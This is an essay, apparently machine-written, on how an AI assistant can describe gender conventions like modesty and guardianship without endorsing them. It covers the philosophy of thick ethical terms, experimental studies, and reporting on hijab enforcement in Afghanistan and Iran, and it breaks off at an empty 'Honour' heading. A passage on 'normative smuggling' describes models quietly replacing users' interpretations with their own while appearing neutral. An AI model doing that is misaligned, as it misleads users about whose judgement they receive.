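# Modesty, Honour, Obedience, Guardianship, Family Values: How an AI Can Report Gender Conventions Without Endorsing Them

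## Words that describe and judge at once

Every society has conventions about how women and men should behave, and many everyday words for those conventions also convey approval or disapproval of the people who keep or break them. English has "modest", "honourable", "obedient" and "chaste", and other languages have their own, often with no close English match. Such words make it hard to explain a convention without taking a side. Travellers, translators and anthropologists have long faced this problem, and AI systems now face it too, because people ask them about customs of every kind.

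Suppose a user asks an AI assistant what a particular community expects of a married woman, and the assistant replies:

> In this community a modest woman obeys her guardian, and so protects her family's honour.

The sentence and the community are invented for illustration, but the sentence is an ordinary one. It is short and fluent, it doesn't contain "should" or "good", and a reader in a hurry would probably take it for plain information.

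Much of the sentence is information that an observer could check by living in the community for a year. She could find out whether each wife has a man whom others treat as her guardian, and whether he is her husband, father or brother. She could watch whether wives ask their guardians' permission before they travel or take a job, and what happens to those who don't. She could note which women the neighbours call modest, and whether a family gets fewer visits or marriage offers after a daughter defies her guardian. She might also find that the sentence is wrong, for example because wives defer to their guardians about travel but not about money.

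No amount of watching would settle the rest. "Modest" commends the woman. "Protects" implies that something worth having was at risk, and "honour" presents it as worth having. "Guardian" suggests care as well as power, and "obeys" hints that the man's orders have some claim on her. Even the grammar contributes: readers can take "a modest woman obeys" as a claim about what such women do or as an instruction, much as people who say "boys don't cry" are rarely reporting on boys. (The user's question was loose in the same way, since what people "expect" of a wife may be what they predict or what they demand.)

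The opening words, "In this community", limit the claim to a place but don't make clear who is praising the wives. The neighbours may regard obedient wives as modest, or the assistant may hold that view itself and only be mentioning where such wives live. A woman who grew up there and left might agree with everything in the observer's notes and still refuse to say the sentence, because saying it would mean siding with the people she left. Her refusal is a good sign that the sentence contains more than the observations.

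### Thick and thin terms

Philosophers call words of this kind thick. A thick term describes something in some detail and is normally used to judge it too, while a thin term is used to judge but describes very little. If we hear that a man did something bad, we learn that the speaker disapproves but almost nothing about the act, which could be stealing a car or forgetting a birthday. If we hear that he did something cruel, we also learn that he made another creature suffer and either enjoyed it or didn't much care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* makes the same point with "selfish", since a bad act is selfish only if the agent puts herself ahead of others to some degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "murder", which seems to condemn an act where "killing" does not.

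Calling someone "chaste" describes their sexual restraint, usually meaning no sex outside marriage, and praises them for it. A man can be chaste, but speakers who prize the quality have mostly looked for it in women. Many people refuse to use the word, even when they accept the facts about someone's conduct, because they reject the sexual morality that "chaste" and "lewd" normally convey, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. If they must say "lewd", they can signal their distance with scare quotes or a tone of voice.

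Just as critics of traditional sexual morals may object to "chaste", atheists are likely to object to "blasphemous", and a committed free-marketeer who sees nothing wrong with selfishness may object to "selfish". A thick term is objectionable for a speaker who rejects the judgement it carries and is therefore unwilling to use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines "objectionable thick term" more strictly, as one whose values people ought to reject. The speaker-relative sense is more useful for a report writer, who can know that a reader objects to "chaste" without deciding whether the reader is right.

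The term "thick concept" comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), though R. M. Hare had drawn a similar distinction between two kinds of evaluative word in 1952. Williams's examples include treachery, brutality and courage, which seem to express "a union of fact and value". He described the application of such concepts as both world-guided and action-guiding. "Modest" is world-guided because whether a woman counts as modest by her neighbours' standard depends on what she did. The neighbours can get it wrong, for example if they hear that she travelled alone and learn later that her brother was with her. The word is action-guiding because, once they agree that she is modest, they have a reason to praise her, copy her or want her as a daughter-in-law, although other reasons may outweigh it.

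Philosophers disagree about whether the approval is part of the word's meaning or comes only from the way people use the word. Here, "carried judgement" means the approval or disapproval that a thick term normally conveys, however it does so.

### Thick description

Anthropologists use "thick" in a different sense. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase "thick description" in the 1960s, and Clifford Geertz made it famous in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), where he retells Ryle's story of boys rapidly contracting their right eyelids. One boy has a twitch, another is winking at a friend, and a third is making fun of the wink. The third boy may also practise at home in front of a mirror, where he is not twitching, winking or yet mocking anyone. A camera would record the same movement each time, and a thin description reports only that movement. A thick description also explains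 who is signalling what to whom, and under which shared code. Geertz thought the anthropologist's main job was to sort out these layers of meaning.

Williams seems to have borrowed the word "thick" from Ryle and Geertz, but a thick description in their sense need not evaluate anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose a woman draws her headscarf forward when a man enters the room. A thin description mentions only the movement of her hand and the cloth. A thick one explains that the man is her husband's elder brother, that wives in this household cover their hair before senior in-laws, and that everyone present would have noticed if she had not. It explains the gesture without approving of it. "Chaste", however, is thick in Williams's sense, and "She is chaste" praises the woman while explaining almost nothing. The word "thin" is even more confusing, because a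 thin description leaves judgement out while a thin term such as "good" is nearly all judgement.

The one real connection between the two ideas is that many thick concepts depend on culturally specific information. "Chaste" has a use only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and "noble" only within a certain kind of honour culture, so explaining such a word means explaining the culture as well.

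Recent writing on AI mostly follows the anthropologists. *Culture in the Code* (2026) criticises the usual technical remedies for bias, such as better data and debiasing algorithms, as thin because they apply abstract categories regardless of what things mean to the people involved. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) proposes using thick description to represent human culture in AI systems, and *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) argues that the field measures thick concepts with thin metrics. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) draws on both the philosophers and the anthropologists in calling for "thick models of value", which are structured representations of what people care about and why.

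Mixing the two may do no harm in a project of that kind, but it can when an assistant is trying to report a convention. Geertz's approach calls for more of what a custom means to those who keep it, and the handiest source for that meaning is their own vocabulary, with words like "modest", "honour" and "guardian". An answer can therefore become thicker in Geertz's sense and also take on the community's judgments.

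### Using a word, mentioning it, and endorsing it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the difference with two sentences. The speaker of "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while the speaker of "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about the word itself. Similarly, a villager who says "My sister is modest" uses "modest", and a visitor who says "'Modest' is a word I heard every day there" mentions it.

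The distinction between using words and mentioning them is easy to illustrate but hard to define, and a speaker can do both at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: Quine said that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature". The quoted words do their normal job in the sentence and also show the reader how Quine put it. Newspapers often quote this way, and so does an assistant that puts quotation marks around "modest" in a sentence of its own. Speech has no obvious counterpart to quotation marks, so they may be lost when an assistant reads its answers aloud.

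A writer reports a convention by saying what it is, who holds it and what follows from breaking it, and endorses it by conveying, openly or through word choice, that the convention or its judgement is right. Mentioning a word rather than using it often helps a writer report without endorsing, but doesn't guarantee it. "'Modest' is exactly the word for her" mentions the word and still endorses the judgement. "They are right to expect it of her" endorses the convention without any thick term. A writer who refers to a family's so-called "honour" mentions the word to sneer at it, which is no closer to a plain report than praise would be.

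Williams thought an outsider could report a community's use of such a word without adopting it. A sympathetic observer can learn to follow the community's talk, predict how its members will apply the word and even join in their discussions of it. He compares this to slang at a school where members call one of the buildings "Weeds" and only they may use the name. An outsider cannot properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can say that Smith said so and that what Smith said is true. This is harder with a thick term, because the outsider may have no word of his own for exactly the same things, but he can still speak of "what they call" modest.

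### Why the problem is acute for an AI system

The slang example works because everybody knows who belongs to the school. Similarly, when a grandmother says that a modest woman obeys her guardian, her listeners know whose values she is expressing, and they defer to her or discount what she says accordingly. An AI assistant has no recognised place in the community, so its readers can't easily tell whose approval the word "modest" expresses, and some will read it as a neutral description.

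Its readers also want different things. A bride from the community may ask how to get on with her in-laws, a midwife from another country may need to know whose agreement a patient will want before treatment, and a local campaigner may be collecting facts for a case against guardianship. If all three received the sample sentence, the campaigner would see the judgment in it, but the midwife might absorb it without noticing. If the assistant avoids "modest" altogether, the bride may find the answer cold or suspect that the assistant looks down on her family. A human author usually writes for one of these readers, but the assistant has to answer them all, often without knowing which one is asking.

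*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when a large language model (the kind of system behind most AI assistants) uses only one of a term's several legitimate interpretations. People do this too, but the paper gives reasons to treat the machine case separately. Because a model is cheap and always available, it answers a great many questions and repeats any leaning it has across all of them. Users often treat its polished prose as the final answer, whereas a person's reply might have started an argument. Courts and clinics also have recognisable procedures and identifiable authors whose decisions others can contest, and a model's choice of meaning typically has neither.

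The sample sentence fits the pattern. People in the community may well disagree about whether modesty is a matter of dress, speech or obedience, and about whether a wife who overrules a reckless guardian is any less modest. The sentence settles both questions in four words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "normative smuggling" when a model's own criteria replace the user's while the result looks neutral. Their examples of lost plurality include "Fatwa Engines" and "Digital Rabbis", systems that reduce a many-sided religious tradition to a single meaning. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often the harm occurs. It also accepts that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful.

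A model's natural wording may also lean against the community it describes. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), models that ranked moral concerns by importance tended to put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, the concerns that words like "obedience" and "chaste" draw on. They mostly justified the ranking in universal terms and allowed that it could change with context. This evidence is modest, since the models were describing themselves in the abstract and newer ones have since replaced them. Still, it suggests that an assistant left to its own phrasing might write, to invent a second sentence, "In this community wives must submit to male control to spare their relatives embarrassment." Much the same year of observation would support that sentence, but the bride would have as good a reason to object to it as the campaigner had to object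 to the original.

Whether an assistant should ever judge a convention openly is a separate decision, which depends partly on its developer's rules. An assistant that aims to report can handle a thick term in three main ways. Neutral paraphrase replaces the term with a description in words meant to carry no judgement of the convention. Quotation with attribution keeps the term and names the person, group, text or law that uses it. The local word with a gloss keeps the community's own term and adds a short explanation. Geertz does this in a Moroccan field note with *'ar*, the compensation that a robbed trader claimed, which was four or five times the value of the stolen goods.

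## Where the judgement sits in a thick term

A writer who has called a woman "modest" can try to take back the praise by adding a disclaimer, putting "not" into the sentence, or saying that her neighbours call her that. Whether any of this works depends on where the praise comes from. If it is part of what "modest" means, the writer may have to give up the word, but if it comes from the way people usually talk, a well-placed remark might be enough.

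Philosophers have debated this mostly through the examples "chaste", "lewd" and "cruel", and three answers have serious defenders. Pekka Väyrynen, who defends one of them, also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts, so its survey of the dispute comes from someone who has taken a side.

### Three accounts

Most philosophers who write about thick terms hold that the judgement is part of the word's meaning. On this semantic account, just as "Anna is a widow" is true only if Anna's spouse has died, "She is modest" is true only if she shows a certain restraint and is good in some way for showing it. If someone says that mocking a nervous child was cruel and not bad in any way, most listeners hear a contradiction. The semantic account offers the simplest explanation, which is that the statement does contradict itself.

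Brent Kyle, in *Review of The Lewd, the Rude, and the Nasty*, adds an argument that the meaning of "cruel" includes a judgement. A person who thinks it cruel to help someone flourish at nobody's expense has misunderstood the word, and philosophers take this to show that its meaning includes some description. Kyle applies the same reasoning to judgement, because a person who thinks one can be cruel without being bad to anyone seems just as confused.

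Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic locate the judgement in what the speaker presupposes, or takes for granted. Someone who says "Anna has stopped smoking" takes for granted that Anna used to smoke. Someone who calls a woman modest asserts that she shows restraint and takes for granted that such restraint is good. This fits how people react when they reject the standard. A friend who knows that Anna never smoked won't want to answer yes or no when asked whether she has stopped. Väyrynen (2009) points out in *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials* that many people are just as comfortable calling abstinence "neither chaste nor unchaste" because they see nothing good in it of the relevant kind.

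The presuppositional account also suggests how approval can spread unnoticed, since listeners usually go along with a presupposition unless they have a reason to challenge it. The account has more trouble with listeners who do have a reason, such as people who reject Catholic sexual morality. A speaker can hardly expect them to grant that chastity is good just to keep the conversation going. Väyrynen argued that, on this account, anyone who says "chaste" to such an audience must be speaking inappropriately or only for effect, and he asked what evidence there was that speakers change their purposes so neatly to suit their listeners. In his encyclopedia entry, he allows that newer work in linguistics may have an answer.

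Väyrynen's account, set out in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), is pragmatic, meaning that the judgement arises from how people use the word in conversation. English speakers rarely say "chaste" neutrally, and they know this, so listeners assume by default that anyone who uses the word accepts the judgement. The judgement stays in the background because the main point of "She is chaste" is that the word fits her. The speaker takes the judgement for granted but needn't suppose that the listener shares it, so an unsympathetic audience poses no special problem. Väyrynen also thinks that a woman could grow up using "chaste", come to reject the standard, and still be able to tell whom her old friends would call chaste. If that means she still has the concept, then approval isn't essential to it.

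This is different from the ordinary kind of hint that philosophers call a conversational implicature. If a friend invites you to a party and you reply "I have to work", she will conclude that you can't come, although you haven't said so. Such hints mostly disappear when you negate the sentence, and she wouldn't conclude from "I don't have to work" that you can't come. Simon Blackburn has sometimes suggested that thick terms convey judgements by implicature, but the approval in "modest" is more likely to survive negation.

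### Why neither "yes" nor "no" will do

Linguists call this kind of persistence projection, and they test for it by putting a sentence into forms that cancel its ordinary consequences. "Anna isn't a widow" doesn't imply that anyone has died, but "Anna hasn't stopped smoking" still implies that she smoked. "She is modest" can become "She is not modest", "Is she modest?", "She may be modest" or "If she is modest, so is her sister." None of these claims that the woman is modest, but they all sound like the words of someone who thinks modesty is a proper thing to look for in a woman. The encyclopedia entry applies the same test to "Isolde is chaste" and reports that people who reject the standard are reluctant to use any of the variants.

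Oscar Wilde showed this reluctance in the 1895 libel trial that Väyrynen cites. He was willing to call a short story "disgusting" and "horrible", but he answered the suggestion that it was blasphemous with "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine." If he had said "yes", he would have condemned the story for irreverence, and even by saying "no" he would have treated blasphemy as a real fault that the story happened to avoid.

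Väyrynen gives the example of an unmarried couple, Brad and Janet, whom the Pope calls chaste. One critic might say that they aren't chaste because they often have sex, and another that they aren't because they abstain but badly want to. The first critic disputes the facts and the second has a stricter idea of chastity, but both accept that chastity is worth having. Neither argument matters to someone who finds the word itself objectionable. She rejects the idea that people are good or praiseworthy for their dedication to not being sexually provocative, and saying that the couple isn't chaste doesn't express that.

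She can say "no" if she immediately explains herself: "No, they aren't chaste. Holding back like that doesn't make anyone good." Väyrynen treats this as metalinguistic negation, in which a speaker objects to something about an utterance other than its truth. Someone who says "He's not rich, he's filthy rich", for example, is objecting that "rich" is too weak. She could also say "yes" if she adds "but that's no reason to praise them", although Väyrynen is less sure how natural this sounds.

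An assistant is in the same position when a user asks, "Are women there modest?" Answering either yes or no accepts the user's standard. This is true even if the answer isn't intended as praise, because the judgement in a thick term doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions. Väyrynen points out that calling it blasphemous to urinate on a grave conveys condemnation whether or not the speaker means to.

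The projection test relies heavily on philosophers' sense of what sounds natural, and projection may be less uniform than their examples suggest. *PROPRES* (2023) collected human judgements about six kinds of expression that introduce presuppositions, each placed in five sentence environments, and found that whether the presupposition survived depended on the combination of expression and environment. The dataset wasn't designed to test evaluative words, but it is a reason not to assume that approval which survives in "She is not modest" survives equally well in "If she is modest".

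### Taking the praise back

The cancellation test, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, asks whether a speaker can withdraw part of what a sentence conveys without contradicting herself. She can say "Zoe ate some of the cookies, and in fact she ate them all", so "some" only hints at "not all". But "Tom is a bachelor, but he's married" is a contradiction, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

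"She is modest, but I see nothing good in that" falls somewhere between the two. Some listeners will find it odd, and others will conclude that the speaker has unusual views. Väyrynen thinks a similar disclaimer attached to "chaste" sounds questionable in many contexts. Less direct versions seem better. "Whether or not she is modest, it's nothing to her credit" lets the speaker reject the judgement without deciding whether the word applies. Matti Eklund gives an example in which a visitor enjoys a carnival, complains that it wasn't lewd, and hopes it will be next year. The visitor clearly has nothing against lewdness, yet seems to be using the word literally.

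The description in a thick term is much harder to withdraw than the judgement. "She may well be modest, although she shows no restraint of any kind" suggests that the speaker doesn't know what "modest" means, whereas "She may well be modest, although there's nothing good about it" suggests at most that the speaker has an odd opinion. This difference is some of the best evidence that the description and the judgement are attached to the word in different ways.

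Kyle thinks the semantic account can explain the acceptable cases because the scope of words like "any" and "nothing" changes with the context. (A host who says "There's nothing to drink" isn't denying that there is water in the tap.) A show can be bad morally, aesthetically or socially, and perhaps also in a special way describable only as the badness of being lewd. When it sounds fine to say that a lewd show isn't bad in any way, the speaker may be denying only the first three kinds of badness. That leaves the special kind, so she hasn't contradicted herself. Kyle also agrees with another reviewer, Matthew Bedke, that one of Väyrynen's key sentences sounds odd to begin with.

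Whether or not Kyle's point succeeds as a defence of the semantic account, it is a useful warning to anyone writing a disclaimer. "I see nothing good in that" might mean that modesty won't make the woman happy or help her career. Readers could accept this and still think the writer admires her for being modest.

Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, concludes that shifts between praise and blame can't tell us where the judgement in a thick term is located. People sometimes use "modest" as a criticism, as in "You're too modest," which might suggest that praise was never part of the word's meaning. Väyrynen shows that this doesn't follow, even though the conclusion would suit him. "Too" compares the quality with some standard, and a person can have more of a good quality than the standard allows. A father can be too industrious to see much of his children without industriousness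 being a vice.

### Kyle's and Eklund's objections

Kyle accepts for the sake of argument that "Her show isn't lewd" still conveys some judgement, but he denies that this refutes the semantic account. "Anna didn't stop smoking" still implies that she was a smoker, yet nobody concludes that "stop" has no descriptive meaning of its own. Negation affects one part of the word's content and leaves another part intact. "Lewd" could likewise have one judgement in its meaning and a second that survives negation.

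He also has a simpler explanation of why objectors avoid these sentences, which doesn't require a second judgement. When we say that someone isn't happy, listeners tend to conclude that they are unhappy. "She is not modest" likewise suggests that she is immodest, and people who reject the standard don't want to call anyone immodest. Questions and sentences with "may" or "if" raise a different difficulty, because using them suggests that the woman might be modest. If "modest" partly means that her restraint is good, an objector thinks that nobody is modest, and so has no reason to raise the possibility.

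Väyrynen replies that Kyle needs two explanations where the pragmatic account needs only one, though he admits it is debatable whether this makes Kyle's explanation worse overall. Väyrynen's book had appealed to a version of Grice's Razor, the principle that we shouldn't add to the meanings of words what general facts about conversation can explain. Kyle answers that Väyrynen also has to put something into the meaning of "lewd", roughly that a lewd act is an overt sexual display that crosses conventional boundaries. A semantic theorist can replace part of that description with "bad in a certain way", so the semantic account need not be more complicated.

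In *Thickness and Evaluation*, Eklund (2014) imagines an antimoralist who objects to the word "good" because she thinks all talk of good and bad belongs to a corrupt ideology. She wouldn't say that giving to charity is good or that it isn't, ask whether it is, or wonder what follows if it is. Her reasons would be much like those of someone who avoids "lewd". If this behaviour shows that the judgement isn't part of the meaning of "lewd", it should show the same about "good", which is hard to believe.

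Eklund prefers to say that "good" involves two judgements. One is part of the word's meaning, and the other is the approval people show for a way of valuing things when they use its vocabulary without protest. He sees no reason to resist this account for "lewd" or "chaste" once we accept it for "good".

In his encyclopedia entry, Väyrynen replies that Eklund's second judgement may explain why objectors avoid a word, but not why a speaker can apparently suspend the first judgement, as in "whether or not this is a good thing, she is chaste". He also concedes that if people can object to thin terms in the same way, the argument supports a pragmatic account of both thick and thin terms or of neither. He leaves the matter open, though he mentions that Timothy Sundell does argue that thin aesthetic terms are only used to evaluate.

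On suspension, Eklund thinks a principle can help fix what a word means even if the principle is false and competent speakers reject it. "Chaste" might owe its meaning partly to the idea that sexual restraint is good, and still be true of people who are no better for their restraint. If so, a speaker could deny that restraint is good without misusing the word, and the cancellation test would no longer count against the semantic account.

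Eklund's two judgements are worth keeping apart in practice, whichever account is right. Saying "She is not modest" doesn't praise the woman, but it may still express approval of assessing women by their modesty. A campaigner against this practice would object to the second judgement even without the first.

### What the experiments found

Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from philosophers consulting their own intuitions. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, recruited 868 native English speakers online, taught them what "contradict" meant, and excluded 89 who failed the test questions. The remaining 779 read sentences in which an imaginary speaker, Sally, conveyed something and then took it back, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." They rated how far Sally contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely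 not) to 9 (definitely yes).

The thick terms were six positive words, including "honest", "generous" and "courageous", and six negative ones, including "cruel", "selfish" and "rude". Some participants saw them applied to a person's behaviour and others to a person's character. For comparison, other groups saw Sally take back an ordinary hint, or part of a word's plain meaning, as when she called something a couch but denied that she was calling it furniture.

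| What Sally took back | Mean contradiction rating (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's plain meaning | 7.33 |
| Judgement in a negative thick term, behaviour / character | 7.29 / 7.21 |
| Judgement in a positive thick term, behaviour / character | 5.98 / 6.22 |
| Hint that arises in most contexts | 3.04 |
| Hint that depends on a particular context | 2.70 |

Taking back the judgement in a thick term was therefore nearly as contradictory as taking back plain meaning, and much more contradictory than taking back a hint. Willemsen and Reuter think this favours the semantic account, although the judgement was still slightly but significantly easier to take back than plain meaning when positive and negative terms were combined.

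The results count most clearly against the view that the judgement is an ordinary implicature. They are weaker evidence against the presuppositional account, because presuppositions are also hard to deny, as Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge. They are also a weaker test of Väyrynen's account than they seem. Willemsen and Reuter class him among those who treat the judgement as an implicature, but he argues in his encyclopedia entry that implicatures can't explain projection. In the study, Sally always withdrew the judgement directly, which he agrees tends to sound odd, and no participant rated a "whether or not" sentence of the kind he relies on.

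In a commentary on Willemsen, in *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Cepollaro argues that the ratings are compatible with both semantic and pragmatic theories. A semantic theorist can say that participants gave lower ratings because they charitably read the odd sentences non-literally. A pragmatic theorist can say that the ratings were higher because people use thick terms to judge so routinely that the judgement is hard to remove.

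None of the accounts predicted that each negative word would score higher than its positive partner. One possible reason is that we can easily think of someone being too honest, or being honest when kindness mattered more, but struggle to think of someone being cruel in the right amount. Willemsen and Reuter like this explanation but note that it has trouble explaining why the gap also appeared for character, since it is harder to think of cases where an honest character is a bad thing.

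The study doesn't show that the praise in "modest", "chaste", "honourable" and "obedient" is easier to withdraw than the blame in "lewd", though one might expect this because all four are positive terms. Willemsen and Reuter deliberately left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, because people don't widely share the judgements they carry. They also avoided pairs of opposites with the same stem, which would have ruled out "modest" with "immodest" and "honourable" with "dishonourable". Almost everyone approves of honesty, but readers disagree about modesty in women, which might make the praise either easier or harder to take back. Sally was also supposed to be a person, so the ratings don't show how readers would treat the same retraction from a machine.

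Judging a woman favourably is not quite the same as recommending that others behave like her. Willemsen and Martens tested recommendation in three studies in *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?* In the first, 400 people read that Sally was weighing up an option and had written down "Doing this would be" and a single word. They rated how far this would count against or in favour of the option, on a scale from −4 to 4. Positive thick terms averaged 2.39 and negative ones −2.43. The descriptive words ("pragmatic", "uncommon", "ordinary" and "conventional") averaged 1.11, so even these supposedly neutral words counted slightly in the option's favour. In the second study, which recruited 405 people, a friend said the sentence to Sally. Positive terms again averaged 2.39, negative ones −2.10 and descriptive words 0.58.

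The third study asked 601 people whether a speaker could take the recommendation back, for example by calling what Robin did honest and then denying that Robin should have acted that way. People found this far less contradictory than denying plain meaning, with average ratings of 3.80 for evaluative words overall and 8.01 for plain meaning. Ordinary hints averaged 3.66. Positive thick terms scored only 2.36 and negative ones 3.63. Willemsen and Martens chose common, colloquial words and gave "lewd" and "chaste" as examples that didn't qualify, so they didn't test the vocabulary of sexual restraint here either.

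### Disclaimers, negation and "according to"

Suppose an assistant writes, "In this community a modest woman obeys her guardian. This is not an endorsement." On the semantic account, the disclaimer doesn't help much. It either conflicts with the previous sentence or forces readers to stop taking "modest" literally, so a different word would be better. On the presuppositional account, timing probably matters, since a warning before the word can stop readers from taking the approval for granted, while one at the end requires them to give up something they may already have accepted. Disclaimers have the best chance of working on Väyrynen's account, provided they address the judgement itself and are clear enough to overcome a strong reading habit.

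The experiments suggest that the exact wording of a disclaimer matters. "I'm not saying that women should behave like this" withdraws a recommendation, and people found that easy to accept for positive terms. "I'm not saying that this is good" withdraws the praise, and the average rating for doing so was around 6. The figures come from different studies with different sentences, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. But an assistant that ends by saying its answer is for information and not advice has probably withdrawn the recommendation without withdrawing the praise.

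On all three accounts, negating a thick term is an unreliable way to avoid its judgement. Cepollaro and Stojanovic, like Väyrynen, would expect "She is not modest" to still treat modesty as a standard. Kyle would expect readers to infer that she is immodest, and so to take the denial of a compliment as a criticism. To correct a user's claim about a woman's modesty, an assistant does better to say what she did and who objects to it.

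"According to her neighbours, she is modest" is more promising. On the semantic account, the neighbours are responsible for the whole claim, including the praise. Presuppositions are less predictable in reports. If someone reports that Tom says Anna has stopped smoking, many listeners will assume that she used to smoke. On Väyrynen's account, whether the reporter seems to share the praise depends on whether readers think the reporter shares the neighbours' habits of speech. He allows that a historian can write that a regime's "cruel and unjust practices" provoked a rebellion without judging the regime, but a reader could easily suppose that the historian agrees with the judgement.

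The nearest experimental evidence concerns slurs. Cepollaro, Simone Sulpizio and Claudia Bianchi asked people to rate how offensive they found sentences in which one person called another by a slur, and sentences that reported someone else doing so. People rated the reports as less offensive, but still offensive. Väyrynen thinks objectionable thick terms resemble slurs in kind, though perhaps not in degree, so adding "according to" may reduce the approval that "modest" conveys without removing all of it.

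Instead of just writing "according to", an assistant can report the approval along with the word, as in "Her neighbours call her modest because she asks her husband before she travels, and they think better of her for it." This states outright that the neighbours approve, so readers have much less reason to read approval into the assistant's own wording.

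## What each of the five words carries

An assistant that reports a community's approval along with a word has to know what the community approves of, who owes it to whom, and whether any members disagree. The answers depend on the word. "Modesty" and "obedience" describe how people behave, "honour" is a standing that others grant or refuse, and "guardianship" is a power that one person holds over another. "Family values" is a political slogan, and the politicians who use it rarely specify which values they mean.

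### Modesty

English speakers use "modest" for a scientist who plays down her prize, a skirt that covers the knees and a girl who says little in front of strangers. In each case somebody avoids attracting attention, but the word doesn't specify how, and communities that prize modesty have very different rules. In the King James Bible, the First Letter to Timothy tells women to wear "modest apparel" and warns them against braided hair, gold, pearls and expensive clothes, so the worry seems to be showing off wealth at least as much as showing skin. Many Orthodox Jewish wives cover their hair, some with a wig that a stranger would take for their own hair. The Quran's best-known passage on modesty first tells men to lower their gaze, then addresses women's gaze and dress. A traveller told only that people in a town "value modesty" doesn't know whether to take off her earrings, cover her hair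 or avoid giving her opinions.

Where modesty is a custom, relatives and neighbours do most of the enforcing, through advice, gossip and withheld marriage offers. A state can also make it a legal duty, as the Taliban have in Afghanistan. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *The Propagation of Virtue and Prevention of Vice Law* (2024) is an unofficial English translation of the statute, which the Taliban made public in August 2024. Article 13 requires a woman to cover her whole body and her face to prevent *fitna*, which the translators explain as social disorder that can lead to sin. Her clothes must not be thin, short or tight. If she leaves the house for an urgent need, she must also hide her voice. These duties apply around every man who isn't a close relative, and a Muslim woman must also cover herself in front of non-Muslim and "loose" women. Men's duties are lighter. They must cover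 themselves from the waist to the knees and may not look at the face or body of an unrelated woman.

Inspectors from a ministry for virtue and vice enforce the law. Article 24 lets them escalate from advice and a reminder of God's displeasure to harsh words, a fine and up to three days in a public prison. Article 3 defines virtue as every word or deed that Islamic law approves of. A journalist who writes that inspectors were "promoting virtue" in a bazaar therefore repeats both the ministry's name and its judgment that the behaviour it enforces is good.

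The law is in force, but what officials require a woman to wear under it depends on the city and the month. *Enforcement of the hijab requirement in Herat city* (2026), a report by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), says that inspectors there usually insisted on the chador, a loose cloak that leaves the face exposed, and at times on the burqa, which hides the face behind mesh. When news of a burqa order spread in November 2025, the ministry's spokesman replied that "restricting women to one particular type of dress code is completely incorrect". Staff at the city's education department told one woman that she couldn't come in without a burqa, while staff at the virtue and vice directorate told another that she needed a chador and a face mask.

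Between 6 and 8 June 2026, inspectors in Herat arrested at least 30 women and girls for not wearing chadors. The next day security forces fired on people protesting against the arrests and killed a boy. The provincial governor defended the campaign, saying that adherence to hijab was declining daily and that some women had "mental and Sharia illnesses". The Taliban's foreign ministry denied that the Herat directorate had detained anyone. According to Outlook India's *What Did UNAMA’s Afghanistan Rights Report Find*, UN monitors recorded more than 50 occasions between July and September when officials arrested, detained or cautioned women over hijab, and most of the arrests were again in Herat.

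Many women in Iran no longer follow the law that has required them to cover their hair in public since the early 1980s. Gulf News' *Iran's women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them* recounts that Iran approved tougher penalties in 2024 but halted them after its Supreme National Security Council intervened. The older rules still apply, and officials disagree about how strictly to enforce them. The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) reports that the new head of the Basij militia told his commanders to handle the issue without harming internal cohesion. Punishment is inconsistent but can be severe. In June 2026 a court in Qom sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight colleagues to 74 lashes each after she livestreamed a performance with bare shoulders and uncovered hair.

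Karimi and Lister's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, which reports that case, also describes how the authorities use modesty as a charge. The rights group HRANA complains that they pursue people for "violation of modesty" and "violation of norms", which it calls vague concepts. A café owner who wanted to stay open would struggle to work out from these terms which sleeves are too short.

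People who defend modesty in Iran don't all defend the same thing. Prayer leaders describe hijab as part of the country's cultural identity, and the editor of the hardline newspaper *Kayhan* says that enforcing it is both a legal obligation and a religious duty. Alireza, a clothing seller in The Times of Israel's *Iranian women defy restrictions to embrace clothing freedom*, wants people to observe "proper standards of modesty" and avoid revealing outfits, but he doesn't mind if the authorities ease the restrictions. An assistant that divided Iranians into supporters of compulsory hijab and opponents of modesty would leave out views like his.

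You also can't tell what a woman thinks from whether she wears a scarf. Niyusha, who works in a jewellery shop, told the same reporter that she goes bareheaded where she sees other women doing so and covers up where people expect it, because somebody might stop her. In Fakti's *How the Tehran regime plans to force women to cover their heads*, a Tehran lawyer disputes the idea that women who follow the dress code are the ones who represent Iranian values. Even the Friday prayer leader of Mashhad, a prominent defender of the rule, seems to think the convention is changing. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *إيرانيات يتحدين القيود ويخترن ملابسهن بحرية*, he warns that going unveiled is becoming a custom.

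The word "modest" praises a woman's restraint and usually implies that her restraint is other people's business. Alireza and Niyusha disagree about that implication. They might agree about which outfits are modest and still disagree about whether a stranger has any right to comment on what a woman wears.

### Honour

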